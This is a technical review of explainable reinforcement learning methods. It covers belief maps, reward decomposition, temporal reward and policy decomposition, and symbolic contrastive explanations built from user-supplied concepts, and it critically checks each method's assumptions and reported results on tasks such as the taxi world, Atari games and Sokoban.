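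These Q-values had not converged. Without discounting, every reward in the taxi world is a whole number and every move has a predictable result, so the correct Q-values are whole numbers. A wrong move can lower the total by at most 2, since the taxi can always drive back, but the second gap is 4.21. Driving into a wall wastes one move, so the last gap should be 1. No trip from any square needs more than 18 actions, so the best action should always be worth at least 2 points, but its learned value is −2.37. The agent tries inferior actions less often, which probably explains why their values are the furthest from converging.

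"Stuck" is therefore slightly misleading. After full training, the map for driving into the wall would be the map for going north plus one extra visit to the current square. Rescaling can hide this, and Yau and colleagues scale their maps to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. If they do so by dividing each map by its own peak, the extra visit doubles the peak on the current square, which halves the scaled values along the rest of the route. The difference picture would then highlight the whole route, although the two futures differ by one wasted move.

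### Is forward simulation enough?

One NeurIPS reviewer argued that the case for Yau and colleagues' belief maps depends on mismatches between the maps and simulation, and called simulating the agent "a pretty easy thing to do". After reading the reply, the reviewer accepted that one can engineer cases in which the agent's expectations are wrong and the map shows it. The reviewer thought such cases probably arise in practice too, but wanted experiments to confirm this. Another reviewer noted that the paper compared belief maps with only one other explanation method, simulation.

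Yau and colleagues reply in the published paper that their maps show what the agent learned during training, not how it behaves when tested. The taxi's Q-values support this reply better than the examples they emphasise. Simulating a successful trip by the shortest route would give a total of at least 2, which would not explain the Q-value of −2.37. The belief map adds up to −2.37, so it would show which expected visits or missing deliveries lower the value. Nobody created this mismatch deliberately, although further training would remove it.

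The blackjack example is weaker evidence for belief maps than it seems, because anyone who kept the stored hands could do without a map. A reviewer suggested that when an agent learns from stored data, an investigator could build a model of the environment from the same data. If the data exaggerate the risk of going bust, the model will too, and simulating the agent in it should reproduce the agent's mistaken expectations. Once learning has converged, the simulation results would match the belief map.

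Belief maps are most useful when the training data are gone or the agent has not finished learning. Both are common with deep Q-networks, which overwrite old experience as they train. But a deep Q-network's belief map is not guaranteed to match its Q-values, and Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best on problems small enough for tables. A convincing test would check whether engineers given agents with ordinary faults can use belief maps to find causes that simulation misses.

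### Consequences in words

Saulières counted 31 works up to 2024 that explain an action by its expected outcome, fewer than the 54 that rank the features of the current state. Of the 31, sixteen forecast states, ten rewards, five sequences and one later actions, with some works in more than one group. Saulières lists belief maps under sequences, although the maps record totals and show little about order.

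Yau and colleagues compare their method with the simulation method from van der Waa and colleagues' *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences*. The simulation method needs a model that predicts the next state, and it can learn this model if none is supplied. Small classifiers translate each simulated state into concepts such as "next to a trap", and another function translates actions into good or bad outcomes. The program simulates the agent's policy and the user's alternative, then reports the consequences that occur under only one of them.

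The bonus that steers the agent towards the user's alternative fades with distance from the current state, in proportion to $e^{-(d/\sigma)^2}$. Beyond a few multiples of $\sigma$, the agent returns to its usual behaviour, so the user can ask about a short detour without changing the rest of the trip. However, the printed formula bases the bonus on the difference in immediate reward between the two actions. On a grid where both moves have the same penalty, that difference is zero, so the bonus would have no effect.

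For environments with chance events, van der Waa and colleagues suggest simulating the most probable transition at each step. This can hide a large risk. If each of ten moves has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the simulation shows a run with no failures, which happens only 35 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues object to forecasts that play no part in the agent's own calculation, and their objection applies to simulated consequences too.

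### Splitting the value by type of reward

Reward decomposition builds the explanation into that calculation. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into meaningful types, such as fuel costs and a landing bonus, and had the agent learn a separate Q-value for each type. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum. For each type $c$, the update is

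$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_c + \gamma Q_c(s',a^+) - Q_c(s,a)\big], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a').$$

All the types use the same next action $a^+$, so they all describe the same future. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the separate values converge to the correct ones when they are stored in tables. To explain a choice, they subtract the rejected action's value from the chosen action's value for each type and show the differences as bars.

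The Hybrid Reward Architecture, an earlier method for faster learning, calculated the value of each reward type as if the agent would next take the best action for that type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this fails in a grid with gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. Directly below the treasure, the agent kept driving into a wall until time ran out. The method calculated the treasure value as if the agent would take the treasure next, and the gold value as if it would go for the gold. The sum therefore included both rewards after another bump into the wall, which made bumping look better than taking the treasure.

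Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. One agent landed safely but based its decisions almost entirely on shaping rewards, which are extra points that designers add as hints, such as points for flying slowly or getting close to the pad. The crash penalty had hardly any influence, even near the ground. Splitting the values also exposed a bug in an agent trained with the Hybrid Reward Architecture. Some components that could only receive penalties had large positive values, and the researchers traced the error to the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights. This is strong evidence that the method is useful for debugging, because a positive forecast for a penalty is wrong regardless of how anyone judges the agent's behaviour.

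Reward decomposition is a coarser version of a belief map. Multiplying every cell of a converged map by its reward and adding up the cells of each type gives the decomposed Q-value. For the taxi, this would replace 3,000 numbers with three, one each for driving, deliveries, and wrong pickups or putdowns. These numbers show the taxi's expected gains and losses, but not where they would occur. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends the approach to actor-critic agents.

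### Forecasts of features that the agent uses

Lin and colleagues' embedded self-predictions forecast features chosen by a designer instead of reward types. In Lunar Lander and cartpole, agents with these forecasts built in performed statistically indistinguishably from ordinary deep Q-networks by the end of training, over ten runs. In Tug of War, a strategy game with thousands of possible actions, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game against the opponent it trained with. When Lin and colleagues compared the forecasts with simulated outcomes, the errors were small by the end of training.

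Lin and colleagues tested one explanation against a known symmetry. With the cart near the right edge of its track, the agent pushed left, and the explanation gave the cart's position as the main reason. In the mirrored situation, the agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again, towards the edge, because the forecast about the pole's angle outweighed the one about the boundary. The fault is therefore in how the agent values the left side of the track, which it had presumably rarely visited in training.

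In Tug of War, where players buy buildings that produce troops, the agent lost to an unfamiliar opponent because it added only one building when a large attack was approaching its bottom base. It correctly forecast that buying more would defend the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would inflict elsewhere by saving money. Lin and colleagues suggest training against more varied opponents, since the agent had probably never lost to such an attack. They did not report retraining it to test this explanation.

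### Predicting when each reward will come

Both kinds of decomposition still add up rewards or features over the whole future, so they do not show when anything happens. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate the problem with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, splits these values by time step:

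| Steps ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes bring 4 points before discounting. The drone prefers the coins because they come sooner.

For each action, the network outputs the next $N$ expected rewards and one number for everything after that. Let $v_i(s,a)$ be the discounted reward expected $i$ steps ahead, and let $a^*$ be the action with the highest total in the next state. The training targets are

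$$
\begin{aligned}
v_0(s,a) &\rightarrow r,\\
v_i(s,a) &\rightarrow \gamma\, v_{i-1}(s',a^*) \quad \text{for } 1 \le i < N,\\
v_N(s,a) &\rightarrow \gamma\,\big[v_{N-1}(s',a^*) + v_N(s',a^*)\big].
\end{aligned}
$$

A reward expected three steps from now is two steps away from the next state, so each forecast shifts by one place at the next state. The forecasts add up to the Q-value. Towers and colleagues found that training on this total alone did not produce the right breakdown, which is unsurprising because many sequences of rewards have the same total.

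For long games, one output can cover several steps. If each output covers two steps, the drone's forecast for going down becomes 0.95, 1.76 and 0.81. Grouping steps keeps the network small but makes the timing less precise.

A belief map for an Atari game would need a cell for every possible screen and action, whereas this method needs only $N+1$ outputs per action. Towers and colleagues started from trained deep Q-networks and trained new networks to imitate them, first on a million steps of the old network's stored experience and then on four million steps of new play. With 25 separate rewards, one training run gave these scores:

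| Game | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Changing the number and grouping of the rewards did not significantly lower the final scores, based on three runs of each variant. Training ran about 10 per cent more slowly, at 248 steps per second compared with 274.

The explanations describe the retrained network, not the original. The two had similar Q-values, but Yau and colleagues' proof shows that similar Q-values can correspond to different expectations of future events. The forecasts are more likely than a belief map to be faithful to the retrained network, because it adds them up to choose its action. Changing a forecast can therefore change what the network does.

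In Space Invaders, a retrained agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot an alien. It predicted the nearest two rewards sharply, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, but spread the fourth over steps 30 to 40. In the underwater shooting game Seaquest, the forecasts for firing and waiting showed an early reward for one and a slightly later reward for the other, with no difference after that. Towers and colleagues judge such forecasts by whether they make sense in the game. Counting how often the rewards arrived when predicted would be a stronger test.

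They also combine the forecasts with saliency maps. In Breakout, the map for the reward one step ahead highlighted the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead put more weight on the bricks. An ordinary saliency map of the value estimate merges these near and distant effects. The earlier cautions about saliency maps still apply, and moving the ball or the bricks would test whether the forecasts depend on them in this way.

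Temporal Reward Decomposition shows when rewards are expected, which a Q-value does not, but it has no map over states. It therefore can't distinguish two routes with the same rewards at the same times, the ambiguity that led to belief maps. In the task from Yau and colleagues' proof, both best routes earn 0 and then 2. The taxi's two routes from Red to Blue also produce identical forecasts.

### Predicting chosen events step by step

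Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, let the user choose what to forecast. For an outcome $o$, such as a reward or an event, the expected future outcome $h$ steps after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$O_h^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\big].$$

If $o$ is 1 when the taxi refuels and 0 otherwise, this is the probability that it refuels at exactly that step. The explanation is a list of these probabilities up to a chosen horizon $H$. Since each outcome lies between −1 and 1, outcomes beyond the horizon can change the discounted total by at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$.

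The method first learns running totals. Let $F_h(s,a)$ be the discounted amount of the outcome over the next $h$ steps, with $F_0 = 0$. After each move, the program updates

$$F_h(s,a) \leftarrow F_h(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,o + \gamma F_{h-1}(s',a') - F_h(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action that the policy would take next. Subtracting neighbouring totals gives the forecast for one step:

$$O_h(s,a) = \frac{F_{h+1}(s,a)-F_h(s,a)}{\gamma^h}.$$

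Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the totals converge when stored in tables, under conditions like those for Q-learning. The data can come from a different, more exploratory policy, which matters for explaining why the agent rejected an action it rarely takes. Towers and colleagues' shifted targets can also use such data to learn single-step reward forecasts directly, and the same rule would work for other outcomes, although Ruggeri and colleagues argue that learning single-step forecasts directly would rule out using another policy's data.

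Their experiment adds fuel and traffic to the taxi world. The tank holds 20 units, each move uses one, and 10 per cent of moves fail because of traffic but still use fuel. Running out of fuel brings a penalty of 100. After training a nearly optimal policy, they trained forecasts for six events: putdown, pickup, refuelling, failure, traffic and movement.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi was likely to pick up the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and deliver them at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it was likely to refuel first and not reach the passenger until step 18 or later. One unit matters this much because the trip takes eight successful moves, and a taxi that never turned back would run out of fuel about 7 per cent of the time with 10 units and 23 per cent of the time with 9. The forecasts also showed a small chance of refuelling with 10 units, because the taxi changes its plan if it meets traffic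 early.

In another state, the policy preferred going south, despite a probability of about 0.5 of running out of fuel at step 6. The route needs six moves, and there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one fails, so the taxi had almost no fuel to spare. Going east meant refuelling first, but Ruggeri and colleagues found that this route was longer and had a similar overall risk of running out. A single Q-value would not show when each risk occurs.

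Ruggeri and colleagues compared the forecasts with exact probabilities over the states from 10,000 episodes. The mean squared errors were below 0.0006 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. The largest errors are less reassuring. Depending on the event, they averaged between 0.12 and 0.28 over ten runs for actions that the policy chose, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. Most events are very unlikely at most steps, which keeps the average error low even if a few forecasts are badly wrong. For most events, the worst errors were larger for the rejected actions, which contrastive explanations depend on.

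Unlike belief maps, these forecasts can be learned after the policy has been trained, using new experience of the environment. They therefore predict what the agent will do now rather than what its Q-values contain, which makes the method closer to forward simulation. However, it covers all possible runs and doesn't need a simulator when someone asks a question.

A later outcome forecast shows places only if the user defines an event for each place. Giving every cell of the original taxi's belief map its own forecast for 30 steps would take 90,000 numbers for each state-action pair. Separate probabilities also don't show which events occur in the same run. If the taxi has a 50 per cent chance of refuelling at step 4 and a 50 per cent chance of failing at step 10, the failures might all follow refuelling or never follow it.

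### What later work has taken up

Size is still the main obstacle to a full map. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026), which concerns agents that learn a series of tasks, notes that the same table of future state-action visits does not scale to large state spaces, and compresses it into a smaller set of features. Saulières describes a compromise designed for explanation, a 2023 method by Tsuchiya and colleagues. The user names types of state, and extra networks learn how much each type contributes to the Q-value.

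*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) forecasts actions instead of states or rewards. It trains a policy to output its current action and its next few, with one objective for good performance and another for predicting the later actions correctly. In 2020, one of Yau and colleagues' reviewers asked why future states should reveal an agent's intent better than future actions. For the ordinary taxi, a list of moves is enough to trace the route on the map. In traffic, the same moves could lead to different squares, and the list wouldn't show whether the agent expected the taxi to arrive.

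Some developers still prefer simulation. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to answer questions about agents, splits Q-values by type of reward and by time. For the split by time, it simulates the most probable future, as van der Waa and colleagues did, because the methods of Towers and Ruggeri would require retraining the agent. That reason applies less to Ruggeri and colleagues' method, which trains only the forecasts and leaves the policy unchanged. Direct comparisons could settle which approach finds more faults, but they are uncommon. Only 55 of the 238 works on explaining agents in Saulières's survey compare their explanations with another method's.

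## Explaining one decision with a symbolic model in the user's terms

A simulation can show that an alternative fails without making clear why. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key by going along the lowest level and jumping over a skull. If a user asks why the agent doesn't walk left, a replay will show the player dying, but someone who doesn't know the rules may not realise that touching the skull was the cause. Sreedharan and colleagues want the answer to be in the user's own words: moving left works only if there is no skull on the left.

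Their method runs the user's foil in a model, which can be anything that turns a state and an action into a next state and a cost, such as a simulator or a neural network trained to predict them. If the foil fails partway through or misses the goal, the program searches for a precondition that was false. If the foil reaches the goal at a higher cost than the agent's plan, the program searches for a rule about costs. If the foil is as good as the plan or better, the agent could switch to it.

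In their main example, the agent's plan costs 20 and the user suggests two foils. One has the player walk left into the skull. The other has the player attack the skull, an action that isn't in the original game, and then reach the key at a cost of at least 500.

### Translating states into concepts

The model may represent a state as pixels or as the contents of the game's memory. Concept classifiers connect these representations to words, using example states in which each concept is true or false. The set $\mathbb{C}(s)$ contains the concepts that are true in state $s$. For the moment before the player hits the skull, this set might be {on lowest level, skull on left}.

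The explanation comes from a symbolic model written in these concepts. Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows action $a$ in the agent's model, and $K(s,a)$ the cost. A symbolic model is a local symbolic approximation for a region $\hat{S}$ of states if every action $a$ has a symbolic version $a^{\mathbb{C}}$, with cost $K^{\mathbb{C}}$, such that for every state $s$ in $\hat{S}$

$$a^{\mathbb{C}}\big(\mathbb{C}(s)\big) = \mathbb{C}\big(T(s,a)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad K^{\mathbb{C}}\big(\mathbb{C}(s),a\big) = K(s,a).$$

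Translating a state and then acting must give the same result as acting and then translating. An action that fails in one model must also fail in the other. The symbolic goal consists of the concepts that all goal states in the region share.

Restricting the model to a region keeps the rules short. Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable* that a player with a sword can safely walk into the skull. Across the whole game, moving left therefore requires "not next to skull or has sword". The player can't get a sword on the first screen, so the rule there is just "not next to skull".

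Sreedharan and colleagues prove that a local symbolic approximation exists for any finite region. The proof gives each state its own concept, so it doesn't show that a person's concepts will be enough. A rule containing "or" counts as a single compound concept, which the program can build without asking the user for more. But the number of compounds grows quickly. With ten basic concepts, 1,023 "or" combinations are false in any given failing state, and with 32, more than four billion are. The experiments avoided this problem by using only single concepts and their negations.

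### Finding a missing precondition

The program doesn't learn the whole symbolic model, only the part that answers the question. When a foil fails, it takes the first action that failed and lists every concept that was false at that moment. Each is a possible missing precondition. The program then takes random walks from states in the plan or the foil, stopping after a set number of steps so that it stays nearby. Whenever it reaches a state $s$ in which the action works, it updates the list $H$ of candidates:

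$$H \leftarrow H \cap \mathbb{C}(s).$$

This removes every concept that is false in $s$, since an action can't require something that was missing when it succeeded.

Suppose four concepts are false when the player walks into the skull: "on top platform", "on ladder", "holding key" and "no skull on left". The program finds that the player can walk left on the top platform without the key, which rules out "on ladder" and "holding key". It then finds that the player can walk left on the lowest level, away from the skull. That rules out "on top platform" and leaves "no skull on left". The explanation is that the foil failed because moving left requires "no skull on left" to be true, and it was false.

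If the list becomes empty, no concept the user supplied can explain the failure, and the program prompts the user for more concepts. If several preconditions are missing, it reports only one, because social science research suggests that people prefer selective explanations. A foil can also run to the end without reaching the goal. For this case, the program adds a final action that works only in goal states and explains why that action failed.

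### Finding a cost rule

No single action has to be at fault when a foil works but costs too much. The program therefore looks for a lower limit on the cost of each action. For a set of concepts $c_1,\dots,c_k$, the abstract cost of an action is the lowest cost in any state where all of them are true:

$$K^{\text{abs}}(\{c_1,\dots,c_k\},a) = \min\big\{K^{\mathbb{C}}(x,a) : \{c_1,\dots,c_k\} \subseteq x\big\},$$

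where $x$ ranges over the states of the symbolic model. Attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, which is already more than the plan's total of 20.

The program goes through the foil one action at a time. From the concepts true just before each action, it picks the one that guarantees the highest cost. If the limits add up to more than the cost of the plan, they form the explanation. Otherwise the program starts again and allows two concepts per action, then three, until it succeeds or runs out of concepts. This is a greedy search and may miss a shorter explanation. (The pseudocode in the main text looks up the concepts after each action instead of before it, but the version in the appendix has the right order.)

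Sampling can make these limits too high. The program estimates each minimum cost from the states it visits, and the lowest cost in a sample is never below the true minimum. If attacking the skull cost less than 500 in a rare state that the random walks missed, "at least 500" would be false.

### How much each sample proves

If the classifiers are perfect, a single case where an action succeeds without a concept present proves that the concept is not a precondition. A success with the concept present is weaker evidence that it is a precondition, because the concept might have been there by chance. Sreedharan and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn this evidence into a confidence score.

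Let $q$ be the share of nearby states in which a concept is true. If the concept is a precondition, it is true every time the action succeeds. If it isn't, they assume that it is true in a share $q$ of the successes, just as it is elsewhere. Starting from even odds, the probability that the concept is a precondition after $n$ successes that all contain it is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+q^n}.$$

For a concept true in 90 per cent of states, $0.9^{10}$ is about 0.35, so ten successes give a confidence of 1/1.35, or 0.74.

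| Share of states with the concept | After 10 successes | After 100 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |
| 90% | 0.74 | above 0.9999 |
| 99.9% | 0.502 | 0.525 |

A concept that is nearly always true would appear in almost every success anyway, so its presence proves little.

The score also helps choose between concepts that fit the same examples. If the taxi drives straight to Blue while the passenger waits at Red, "passenger in taxi" and "passenger not waiting at Red" are both false when the putdown fails. Both are true in every successful putdown, so the search can't eliminate either. But the passenger is in the taxi in a fifth of the 500 states and somewhere other than Red in four fifths. After ten successes, "passenger in taxi" scores almost 1 and "passenger not waiting at Red" scores 0.90, so the program reports "passenger in taxi", which is the more useful concept.

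Classifiers make mistakes, so a single reading can't rule a concept out. In Montezuma's Revenge, classifiers sometimes missed a concept that was present, and the basic search then discarded the right answer and was left with an empty list. The version used in the experiments instead lowers the concept's probability after such a reading and drops the concept only when its probability falls below 0.01. Suppose a classifier is wrong 1 per cent of the time in either direction and the concept is true in 90 per cent of states. One success in which the classifier doesn't detect the concept would lower its probability from 0.74 to about 0.21, and three such readings would be needed to drop it.

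Cost rules get a similar score, with $q$ as the share of all states in which the action costs at least the stated amount. If an action usually costs that much, a high cost near a skull is weak evidence that the skull affects the cost.

### Tests on Montezuma's Revenge and Sokoban

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the searches on the first and fourth screens of Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. They made four foils for Montezuma's Revenge by playing the game themselves. In the three foils on the first screen, the player moves right instead of jumping right, steps off a ledge instead of using the ladder, or walks into the skull. In the foil on the fourth screen, the player moves down towards a crab instead of waiting.

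In one Sokoban variant, the player should turn on a switch before pushing the box. Depending on the version, pushing with the switch off either has a cost of 10 instead of 1 or ends the game. In another variant, pushing from a pink cell has a cost of 10. Each variation had one foil.

The researchers wrote ten concepts for each Montezuma screen. For Sokoban, they asked graduate students who didn't know the research to play and then describe what seemed relevant. Six students produced 25 different concepts for the switch variant, and seven produced 38 for the pink cells. The researchers kept 18 of the first set and 32 of the second, mainly those that came up often enough in the game to train a classifier. They then doubled each list by adding the negation of every concept.

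| Game | Candidates | Average classifier accuracy | Concept recovered | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma, screen 1 | 20 | 99.72% (both screens) | Not on rope; not on left ledge; no skull on left | about 0.5 |
| Montezuma, screen 4 | 20 | 99.72% (both screens) | No crab below | 0.86 |
| Sokoban, switch (cost version) | 36 | 99.46% | State of the switch | 0.9996 |
| Sokoban, pink cells | 64 | 99.34% | On a pink cell | 0.998 |

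The search found the right concept every time, including in the version where pushing with the switch off ends the game. The lowest confidence was 0.511, for a foil on Montezuma's first screen. The appendix gives an average of 0.5044 for the three foils on that screen, which is inconsistent with a minimum of 0.511, but both figures are barely above even odds. The answers on that screen were all negations, such as "no skull on left", which are true almost everywhere.

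The program still chose correctly because about 100 samples were enough to eliminate every other candidate. If the user's list were certain to contain the missing precondition, the last candidate left would have to be it. The score of 0.511 reflects the possibility that the real precondition isn't on the list. Random walks reduce this doubt slowly, since only a state with a skull on the left can show that the skull's absence isn't required. Starting in such states and trying to walk left would test the concept much faster.

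These results show that the searches work when the list of concepts includes the answer. The researchers wrote the Montezuma concepts to cover the failures they had chosen, and their few handmade foils may be easier to explain than the ones users would think of. They also made the Sokoban plans by playing the game, so those tests explain a person's choices rather than a trained agent's.

The calculations also treat the concepts as independent. Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test this assumption, because many of the students' concepts were clearly correlated or described the same thing. They did check their other assumptions on Sokoban. In the switch variant, irrelevant concepts were about as common when an action worked as they were overall, differing by at most 0.018. The assumption about costs was less accurate, with differences of up to 0.11.

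Both games were deterministic. For tasks with chance events, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest running the foil many times and explaining its worst, best or most likely run. The choice matters. In the taxi world with traffic and limited fuel, almost any long route, including the one the agent prefers, runs out of fuel in its worst run.

### The task's reasons and the agent's reasons

The explanation identifies what goes wrong with the foil in the task, but that may not be why the agent avoided it. Two agents might both jump over the skull, one because it predicts that touching the skull is deadly and the other because it learned to jump at that spot on the screen, whatever is there. Explaining both agents with the same simulator and foil would produce the same explanation, although it describes only the first agent's reasoning.

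Sreedharan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's decision process is sound for its model, meaning that the agent doesn't choose a plan that its own model shows to be worse. A planner that compares routes and rejects those that fail nearly meets this assumption. A Q-learning agent doesn't, because its table contains expected total rewards and no predictions of the next state. A simulator has to replace the missing model, so the plan is the only part of the explanation that comes from the agent.

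Sreedharan and Kambhampati accept that reinforcement learning agents often can't be relied on to use their own models correctly. They borrow a distinction from Langley (2019) between a preference account, which explains why one decision is better than another, and a process account, which explains how the system reached it. Their symbolic explanations work well as preference accounts. Presenting these explanations as process accounts could give users false beliefs about how the agent reasons.

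A preference account is enough for a user who wants to know whether the plan is any good. It can also become part of the agent's reasons if the system actually switches to better foils. In that case, the agent may have chosen its plan out of habit, but the system keeps it because the foil failed. An engineer who wants to predict how the agent will behave on a different screen needs a process account.

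Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest testing whether an explanation applies to the agent by changing the concept it names and checking whether the agent acts differently. In Montezuma's Revenge, an investigator could remove the skull. If the agent still jumps, the explanation described the game correctly but not why the agent jumped. If it stops jumping, it responds to the skull, though not necessarily because it expects to die. Atrey and colleagues ran the same kind of test when they moved the tunnel in Breakout. None of the search experiments on Montezuma's Revenge or Sokoban included such a test.

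### Missing concepts and confirmation bias

Users will often leave out a concept that matters. An empty list shows that one is missing, but the list doesn't always become empty. A concept that is true in 99.9 per cent of states has a 61 per cent chance of surviving 500 successful samples even if it has nothing to do with the action, and the program could then offer it as the explanation.

Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that, because the user supplies the concepts, the explanations could easily reinforce the user's existing beliefs. They address this by showing an explanation only if its confidence is above a threshold, which could depend on the harm a wrong explanation would do. For example, if a wrong explanation does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the program should withhold any explanation with confidence below 0.75.

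In Montezuma's Revenge, that threshold would have suppressed all three correct explanations on the first screen. The irrelevant concept that survived 500 samples would have a score of 0.62, higher than any of the correct explanations. The scores therefore can't separate right from wrong explanations when the concepts are very common.

A high score doesn't prevent confirmation bias either. Suppose someone believes that the taxi has a problem with Red, and lists "passenger not waiting at Red" but not "passenger in taxi". The program will report that a putdown at Blue requires the passenger not to be waiting at Red. This is true, and the program's confidence in it rises towards 1 with more samples, but it supports the user's mistaken theory. The list never becomes empty, because the concept is true in every successful putdown. Trying putdowns while the passenger is waiting at Green or Yellow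 would expose the mistake, because the concept is true there and the action still fails, but the search ignores such failures.

When the program does detect a gap, it can help the user find new concepts instead of just requesting a longer list. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) proposes showing the user two states, one in which the action fails and one in which it works, and asking what is present in only one of them. Sreedharan and colleagues also suggest using a saliency map as a hint about where to look. The program would still test any concept the user proposed.

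Sometimes the user has no suitable concept to give. Sreedharan and Kambhampati give the example of the patterns that AlphaGo may look for when it chooses a novel move. The system would then have to teach the user a new concept, and they knew of no work that had begun to address this.

### The argument for a symbolic interface

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that people shouldn't have to understand an agent's internal numbers. They leave open whether an AI system needs symbols for its own reasoning, but people use symbols to communicate, and the interaction should suit people. Making users learn the system's internal representations would put the burden on users when it belongs on the system. Kambhampati and colleagues think that exchanging raw data, such as images, videos and movements, would overwhelm users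 in long tasks that depend on explicit rules.

The symbols have to come from people, directly or through sources such as labelled images. A system that invents its own symbols will optimize them for efficiency, and they may not match any human concept. Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols to supplement pictures and demonstrations.

This is a good argument for building an interface, but it doesn't show that a faithful translation always exists. A policy may depend on a pattern that no short phrase describes. Kambhampati and colleagues also offer little evidence about how much effort the different channels require. They rely mainly on the fact that humans evolved a symbolic language. Sreedharan and colleagues did, however, run two user studies of their own method.

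Users can also give the agent advice through the same interface. In EXPAND, a 2021 system, a person judges an agent's actions as good or bad and labels the objects that matter. An object detector finds those objects on the screen, and the agent learns from both the judgements and the marked regions. The agent still works with pixels. Whether it uses the user's concepts internally matters less for advice than for explanation, because one can measure whether the advice makes it learn faster.

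Even when an explanation uses a shared vocabulary, the user may be unable to follow its reasoning, for example because the plan has hundreds of steps and many chance events. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain It as Simple as Possible, but No Simpler*, call this a gap in inferential capability. Their framework applies a series of simplifying changes to the agent's model and bases the explanation on the simplified model. They apply the framework to planning problems with chance events and describe many earlier methods as special cases of it.

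The search for a missing precondition also simplifies, by keeping only nearby states and reporting one precondition when there may be several. Each simplification makes the explanation easier to follow but leaves out something that may matter in another situation, as the sword does on later screens.

### Obtaining foils and concepts automatically

Sreedharan and colleagues' method needs a complete alternative plan, and few users will type one in. *TalkToAgent* uses language models to turn ordinary questions into alternatives that a program can simulate. A user can ask what would have happened with a different action at one moment, a "more conservative" style of behaviour, or a different policy, such as a simple on-off controller. For a different policy, a language model writes the code.

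This works only if the language model correctly guesses which alternative the user has in mind. According to *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026), earlier research used contrasts to improve language models' answers but did not examine whether the models infer the same unstated alternative as people do. A wrong guess would be hard to notice, because the program would correctly explain why a plan the user wasn't asking about fails.

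Language models can also suggest the concepts. *ExoPredicator* (2025), a system for robot planning, gives a recorded run to a model that handles both images and text, and asks it for a few essential concepts. The system then keeps the subset that lets a planner find, with little computation, plans similar to successful demonstrations. The concepts' names are likely to be readable, since the model learned from human language. But the system selects concepts for their usefulness in planning, so a concept can have a familiar name without being true in exactly the states where a person would apply it.

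Using concepts only for preconditions and costs may also be too narrow. *State2Explanation* (2023) proposes that a concept should draw on human knowledge of the domain and relate to the task's goal. A concept can cover several steps, and some actions may have no conceptual explanation. "Fetching the passenger" would qualify as a concept for the taxi agent, although no single action requires it.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automatically choose concepts from a long list, which people or language models can supply. They then build a new policy that sees only the chosen concepts. Because this policy can't rely on other details of the screen, there is much less doubt about whether the concepts play a part in its decisions.

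Their algorithm looks for concepts that separate states with different consequences. It measures the distance between two states by the largest difference in their Q-values:

$$D(s,s') = \max_a \big|Q(s,a)-Q(s',a)\big|.$$

The policy must treat states with the same concept description alike, so those states should be close together. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest distance between any two states with the same description. Raman and colleagues prove that using the concepts lowers the value of the best policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. This bound is loose, since with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, it allows a loss of up to 20.

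Differences in Q-values don't always change the best action. Before the taxi picks up its passenger, the destination affects the expected reward but not the best action, yet this measure still counts that difference. The algorithm therefore also requires the concepts to separate a set share of the pairs of states with different best actions, which was 75 per cent in the experiments.

Raman and colleagues tested the algorithm on five tasks, including cartpole, Pong and a simulation of insulin dosing, and let it choose a quarter of the available concepts. When the concept classifiers were perfect, it beat three simpler ways of choosing concepts in four of the five tasks, but did poorly in Pong. Most of the available concepts were thresholds on features that people had already defined, such as "ball velocity below −1". The tests therefore show that the algorithm can choose good concepts from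 a list, but not that it can supply missing ones.

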